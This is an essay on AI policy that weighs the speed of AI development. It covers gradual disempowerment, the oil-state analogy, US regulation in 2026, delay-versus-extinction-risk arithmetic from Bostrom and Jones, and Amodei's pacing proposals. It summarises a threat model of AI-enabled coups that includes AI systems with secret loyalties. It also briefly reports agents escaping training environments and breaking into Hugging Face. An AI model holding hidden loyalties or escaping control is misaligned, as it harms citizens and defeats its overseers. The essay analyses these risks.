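Tegmark wants democracies to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning systems that people can control, such as self-driving cars and programs that help design drugs. More general systems would have to wait until their developers could show with numbers that the systems were safe, as makers of jet engines do. He expects China to adopt similar standards out of self-interest, since its leaders do not want to lose control of their technology either.

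This is plausible if both governments think that neither can control such a system. But a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could still be tempted to continue in secret. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the two countries could check on each other. Some compromise may be possible, because Amodei himself says China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. Democracies could use part of that lead to work on safety.

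### Rulers who no longer need people

Winning the race would not settle how the winners treat their own citizens. Governments now have practical reasons to look after people. Most rely heavily on taxes from people's work, so they gain when workers are healthy and well educated. They also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these needs may do more than elections to keep states serving their citizens. It cites research that links public schools and wider voting rights to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers.

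If machines could do all this work, governments might lose those reasons:

1. Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages.
2. Schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive.
3. Machines replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order, and surveillance makes it easier to stop protests before they grow.
4. Rulers can then neglect people, or take away their rights, at little cost to themselves.

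Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their ordinary citizens badly.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately. A minister may ask AI what the law says, then how to change it, and eventually which changes to make. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, so companies mostly make what people want. If AI systems came to control more of that spending, companies would increasingly cater to the AI systems. These changes could reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence the laws that might have stopped them.

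In a milder version, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy or the state. In a more extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The milder version is compatible with abundance. A family could have a large house, excellent medical care and a generous income, but have no way to object if the government decided to stop paying for them.

This argument needs AI to replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while a tenth of essential work still needed people, those people could halt the economy by going on strike. The fourth step is also weaker than the others, because a ruler who no longer gains by educating children will not necessarily close the schools, especially if voters can remove the ruler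 for doing so.

A coup could remove that protection quickly. Normally, the leaders of a coup need many people to take part and many more to stand aside. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways in which very capable AI could change this:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, an army might buy drones that would obey someone at the company that trained them.
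- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Forethought thinks that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

Making AI obedient would not prevent a coup. A model that did whatever its user wanted might pass many safety tests and still be ideal for carrying one out. Amodei therefore wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps through a legal panel that could switch them off. That would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they refuse orders, as long as the people plotting the coup did not also control the switch.

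### What happened in oil states

Oil gives a government income that does not depend much on its citizens' work, so oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. They have turned out very differently from one another.

| Country | Government | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | A stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil | A public fund now holds about $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person |
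| Oman | A monarchy | Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship in which the president's circle keeps most of the oil money | Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 263 in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are the most useful comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt. If they are right, AI could make matters worse than oil did, because drones and surveillance could remove the threat that led some rulers to share.

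Norway is a more hopeful example. Its voters and courts were already strong when the oil money arrived, and they kept the money under public control. Norway may not be an exception, since Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies that are about to receive a windfall from AI, but much less so for people who live under dictators.

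However, Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil. It still needs taxpayers for most of the rest, and its police and soldiers are still human. Norwegian institutions have handled a windfall very well, but they have not had to survive in a state that could do without its citizens.

Tax statistics could give some warning that a country is heading that way. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached 75 percent of revenue, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could work.

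AI also differs from oil in that an AI model becomes obsolete when a rival releases a cheaper one. This could help ordinary people. If competition between AI companies stays strong, a small elite will have less profit to control, unless the profit moves to the owners of chips, power stations and land.

### Whether wealth buys political power

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, are much less worried. They argue that rich people have only a modest effect on politics. They say research consistently finds that campaign spending has a small effect on how people vote. They also point out that most rich countries have progressive income taxes and spend more on social programmes than on anything else, and argue that the rich would have stopped this if they could.

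This shows that the rich often lose, but not that they have little influence. Without their influence, taxes on large fortunes might have been much higher. Campaign spending is also only one way to use money in politics, since a company can lobby officials between elections or threaten to build its next data centre somewhere else. Nearly all the redistribution so far happened while owners still needed workers, who could strike as well as vote. Amodei worries that workers could lose this leverage, which he thinks democracy ultimately depends on.

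Barnett and colleagues have a better precedent in the history of child labour. In farming societies, children often worked from the age of five. When machines later made their work much less necessary, adults sent them to school and banned most child labour. Children were treated far better even though they had become less useful to the economy in the short run. Pensioners are another good example, since governments spend enormous sums on people who have stopped working.

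In both cases, people with power had reasons to be generous. Parents could vote with their children's interests in mind, and employers wanted educated workers. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. These examples are good evidence that people who produce nothing can still do very well in a democracy, but they give little reason to expect the same if elections stop mattering.

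Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate life after work, but the country also shows how much political status can matter. Migrants do nearly all the work there, so being useful evidently doesn't entitle a person to a Qatari pension. Qatar's citizens, however, rely on a ruling family they cannot vote out, and people in an automated economy would need a more dependable claim to support than that.

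### American politics in 2026

The United States government showed in 2026 that it could still restrain AI companies. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the arrangement works in practice.

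These events are evidence against the idea that AI companies are already too powerful to control. They are weaker evidence of democratic control, because officials acted without a new law from Congress. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. Early access lets officials find dangerous models before the public can use them. But if officials kept the most capable models for themselves, they would create one of the conditions Forethought describes for a coup. Amodei welcomed the executive order as a small step but wants compulsory testing by outside experts, with protections against political favouritism.

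Legislators have moved more slowly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to be more open about safety. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be able to build its own successors within one to two years. On that schedule, even a law passed today could take effect too late. The proposals also deal mainly with dangerous models, so passing them would not show that Congress was willing to tax the owners of safe ones.

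In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Accelerationists have not persuaded most voters. But the question did not cover what people would give up for slower progress, such as earlier cures or cheaper services. Politicians may also ignore a common opinion if few people base their vote on it.

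The November midterm elections gave some support to both sides of the argument about money in politics. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, which fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that wealthy donors cannot reliably buy elections. Groups that favour AI safety did well, but they also campaign with donors' money, so the result does not show that money was useless. AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and Democrats won both houses of Congress partly for other reasons. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and its bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

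## Whether faster development is better than slower

A law that slows AI development might prevent harm, but it would also postpone benefits that accelerationists think are far larger. About 60 million people die every year, most from illness and old age, and AI might eventually prevent many of these deaths.

### The cost of delay

Suppose AI leads to a cure for a common cancer in 2036 instead of 2035. The people who die of that cancer in between die because of the delay. Nobody can say in advance who they will be, so politicians find them easy to ignore. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

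Andreessen makes the point most harshly. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes his claim that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". By that standard, a company that killed people by building AI too fast would be guilty too, so the word does not settle which speed is better. The argument behind it has three premises that Andreessen does not spell out:

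1. AI will deliver the cures. So far, AI-designed drugs fail in Phase 2 trials about as often as other drugs.
2. Building AI sooner will bring the cures sooner. If clinical trials set the pace, a model that arrives a year early might bring a cure only a few months early.
3. Haste will not make a catastrophe more likely.

### How much risk a year's delay must remove

If the third premise is false, people have to compare the two kinds of death. Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, unless it killed everyone. A year's delay would then cost about 60 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of killing everyone by:

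60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Different assumptions give different answers. The figures for years of life and future people in this table are illustrative.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Loss if AI kills everyone | Risk cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI prevents every death | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.7 points |
| Present lives, if AI prevents a third of deaths | 20 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.2 points |
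| Years of life, if a cure adds 10 years and the average person has 40 left | 0.6 billion years | 328 billion years | 0.2 points |
| Years of life, if AI gives everyone another 1,400 years | 84 billion years | 11,500 billion years | 0.7 points |
| Present lives and 100 billion future ones | 60 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.06 points |

The figure in the third row is low because most people who die are old, so a cure may give them only a few more years, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children. If AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the figure would go back up to 0.7. Counting future generations lowers the figure a lot. They would lose everything if humanity died out but hardly anything from a delay, since most of them will be born after the cures arrive either way.

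The table leaves out the other benefits of abundance. If AI made life twice as good for everybody, each living person would lose the equivalent of one ordinary year of life from a year's delay, and the average person would lose 80 such years in a catastrophe. Including this benefit adds 1.25 points to the third row. For people who expect normal lifespans, a much better life could therefore be a stronger reason to hurry than preventing deaths.

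On the figures in the first row, someone who puts the total risk at 0.5 percent could not justify a year's delay, because the delay would have to remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could justify it if the year removed only a fourteenth of that risk. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

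Waiting also has dangers, such as war or an engineered pandemic. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed such dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about delay for more than twenty years, and whether he favours it depends on whose interests he counts. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and argued that even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a 10-million-year delay.

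Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the surgery will probably die of the disease anyway.

One argument starts by comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it would raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, where risk is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

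Few people want to wait forever, though. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He therefore also asks how long to wait. In his simplest model, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. Solving the model shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

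(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* is the rate afterwards, and *k* is how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m₀* at one in 40 and *m₁* at one in 1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105, and people should launch superintelligence once the risk falls to 18.6 percent.

But only about 0.7 percent of people die each year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average of 40 years of life left, but it places too many deaths in the near future, so it predicts more than three times as many deaths during a short delay as there would be. This table compares the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives for a death rate of 0.7 percent.

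| Risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at 0.7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

The longest delays in the last column are too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older. Even so, Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends heavily on a death rate that is much too high for the next decade.

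Bostrom then considers more realistic versions. Caring less about the distant future generally makes the best delay longer, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence makes it shorter. He also assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one example, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If people could also choose when to reach AGI, they should follow an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and get there as soon as possible, then pause for about 16 months.

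Accelerationists would like Bostrom's advice to hurry, but it is good advice only if somebody then pauses at the end, as he also recommends. Without the pause, hurrying only shortens the time for safety research. Bostrom says that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a company that stopped for 16 months would probably see its rivals launch first.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than a healthy young person in a rich country. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore want to move faster.

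In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom, however, says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. By the earlier arithmetic, including those interests could cut the break-even figure by more than 90%.

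### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom measures the benefit of AI mainly in years of life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. He admits that he made up the risk figure. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

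yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. In his example, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. That risk is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they put a higher value on staying alive, and they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

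How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money stops making them happier. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, they should continue for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If happiness has a ceiling that no amount of money can raise, they should stop much sooner. In Jones's main example of such a ceiling, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption, because 2 × 6 is more than 10.

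In his second model, people face the whole risk once, when they first use the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Economists use γ to measure how fast extra money loses its value. Happiness has a ceiling when γ is above 1, though at 1.01 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

| What AI does if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
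| Consumption becomes infinite | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Consumption grows 10% a year and life expectancy doubles | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Consumption becomes infinite and life expectancy doubles | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while longer lives justify a large one. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the value of longer lives doesn't diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. If he is right, the best reason to accept the risk from AI is medicine rather than cheap goods, but slow clinical trials limit how much AI can help medicine.

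In this model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, it rises to 91 percent, because all those future people would live longer too. This result depends on adding up years of life across generations. Someone who thinks ending humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would accept much less risk, and Jones acknowledges that many people have that instinct.

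Jones compares using AI with not using it, but does not work out the best time to start. He points out that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the possibility of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best for certain input values.

### Learning about harms before AI spreads

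*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models harms from misuse that are less extreme than extinction. In the model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may also do damage, and society learns over time how likely the damage is. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

Suppose a diagnostic AI would save each of 1,000 hospitals $1 million a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that would cost each of them $20 million. If every hospital adopts it at once, the expected loss is $1.1 billion. If ten hospitals try it for a year, the expected loss is $11 million. The other hospitals can then adopt it if it works, which gives an expected gain of $900 million in the following year.

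Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if its possible damage is large and grows with its productivity. A more powerful AI would be worth more to hospitals, for example, but its mistakes could also do more harm. Companies will move too fast if other people bear part of that harm. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

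The economist Joshua Gans replies that people often learn about a technology's harms only by using it. Gans (2024) shows that this can be a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if users can go back to their old methods when something goes wrong. He also warns that uncertainty about regulation can do harm. According to a study he cites, patenting on medical implants fell 35 percent when the American companies that made them faced a possible extension of product liability.

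In the hospital example, both sides are partly right. The ten hospitals have to use the AI to discover the flaw, and the other 990 are better off waiting. But such a trial does not work for a system that might escape human control, because people could not switch back afterwards.

### Slowing the frontier and slowing use

A government can slow the development of more capable models without stopping anyone from using existing ones. The two policies have very different downsides. Only about a tenth of American workers use AI at work every day, so businesses could keep getting more out of today's models for years, even if nobody trained a better one. Doctors could use them to reduce paperwork, and drug companies could test molecules AI has already designed.

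Slowing the use of AI can delay its benefits without making it much safer. A rule that keeps hospitals from using a well-tested diagnostic tool, for example, does little to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. Bostrom lists this among the ways a campaign for a pause could go wrong, since politicians might respond with paperwork that holds up useful applications and leaves the serious risks unaddressed. Andreessen's complaints about medical licences and building rules are mostly about limits on use, so a person could agree with all of them and still want to slow frontier development.

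Faster adoption of existing AI models also speeds up the development of new ones, because companies pay for new models partly with the money they earn from existing ones. Some benefits, perhaps including cures for diseases that nobody yet understands, may need better models than today's. Existing models can help criminals and escape test environments, so some uses need regulation.

### The turn towards pacing in late 2026

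By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow frontier AI development. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models are much more informative, and he says companies need more time to study them because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

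His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

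Amodei calls this pacing and says it does not mean stopping training or technical progress. He thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. On the most generous assumptions about AI's benefits, a two-year delay would break even if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about 1.5 percentage points.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and control how fast the frontier advances. Under one proposed limit, a company that trained a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Customers could presumably still use the model during that time.

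For now, Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

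On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In 2025 Altman had written that the takeoff had started, but had offered no plan for slowing it down. He and Brockman now said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal, under which companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

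OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one. A model that gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. The measure is simple, but a company could make a model better at hacking or planning without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

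Both companies have given something up to be cautious. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". That is one reason it wants shared rules, since a cautious company loses ground if its rivals can ignore the danger.

### How much time the measures would buy

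Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects of Amodei's measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The delays shown are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The last column applies the earlier break-even figure of 0.7 points a year to the longest delay in each row.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Risk cut needed |
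|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.3 points |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 0.05 points |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Not given | 0.006 points |

For the last measure, Lifland's estimate is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The six-week delay does so little because the company's researchers keep working on better methods while the training run waits. A waiting period slows them more because they have to work without their best AI assistant for a while after every new model.

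Even someone who fully accepts the argument that delaying AI lets people die whom it could have saved should find the 14-day period easy to justify. If AI could prevent every death, a four-week delay would lead to fewer than five million deaths. It would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about one in 2,000. But a delay this short may not lower the risk even that much unless researchers use the time well.

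### Accelerationist replies and competition with China

Accelerationists can answer that slowing down also has risks. Bostrom, who is not against every pause, lists more than a dozen ways one could backfire. If people pause too early and nothing bad happens, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Research could move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, where the public would know less about it. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

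A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If companies stopped training but doubled their computing power each year, the first model after a three-year pause could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Society would have had no chance to get used to intermediate models. This is a serious objection to stopping training while chip production continues, but a much weaker one to a waiting period of a few weeks.

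Politicians most often hear the argument that China would take the lead if American companies alone slowed down. Amodei accepts this as a reason not to stop and calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

But a country that is ahead can slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind. If China were nine months behind, American companies could together take up to nine extra months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei argues similarly that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that Mowshowitz says would help slow or restrain China, including one on chip security. Competition with China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against a short one.

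In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a first step towards cooperation between the two governments. Amodei welcomed the announcement. But a hotline does not slow development, and a joint pause would need inspections. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were about equally advanced, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

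### Critics who want a pause

Lifland thinks Amodei's plan would reduce the danger much too slowly. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

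This plan answers the point about China better than a permanent unilateral ban would, because it includes a way to restart. Its weakness is that the United States would use up part of its lead during the talks, and China might prolong them to catch up. Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how long alignment will take. If it takes one or two more years, the United States might manage it within its own lead, but ten years would require an agreement.

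Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks the driver should stop. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading that each waiting period would last 14 days. If six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, six waiting periods would delay that by only 84 days.

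Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer waiting periods only if its competitors do. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals do not. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Buterin have criticised his arguments.

A company that stopped alone would delay frontier AI development only until its rivals caught up, probably within a few months, and would lose most of its influence over what they built next. Most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness. Governments would find it hard to ignore a leading AI company that gave up its main business because it thought the product might kill everyone, but they might still let its competitors carry on.
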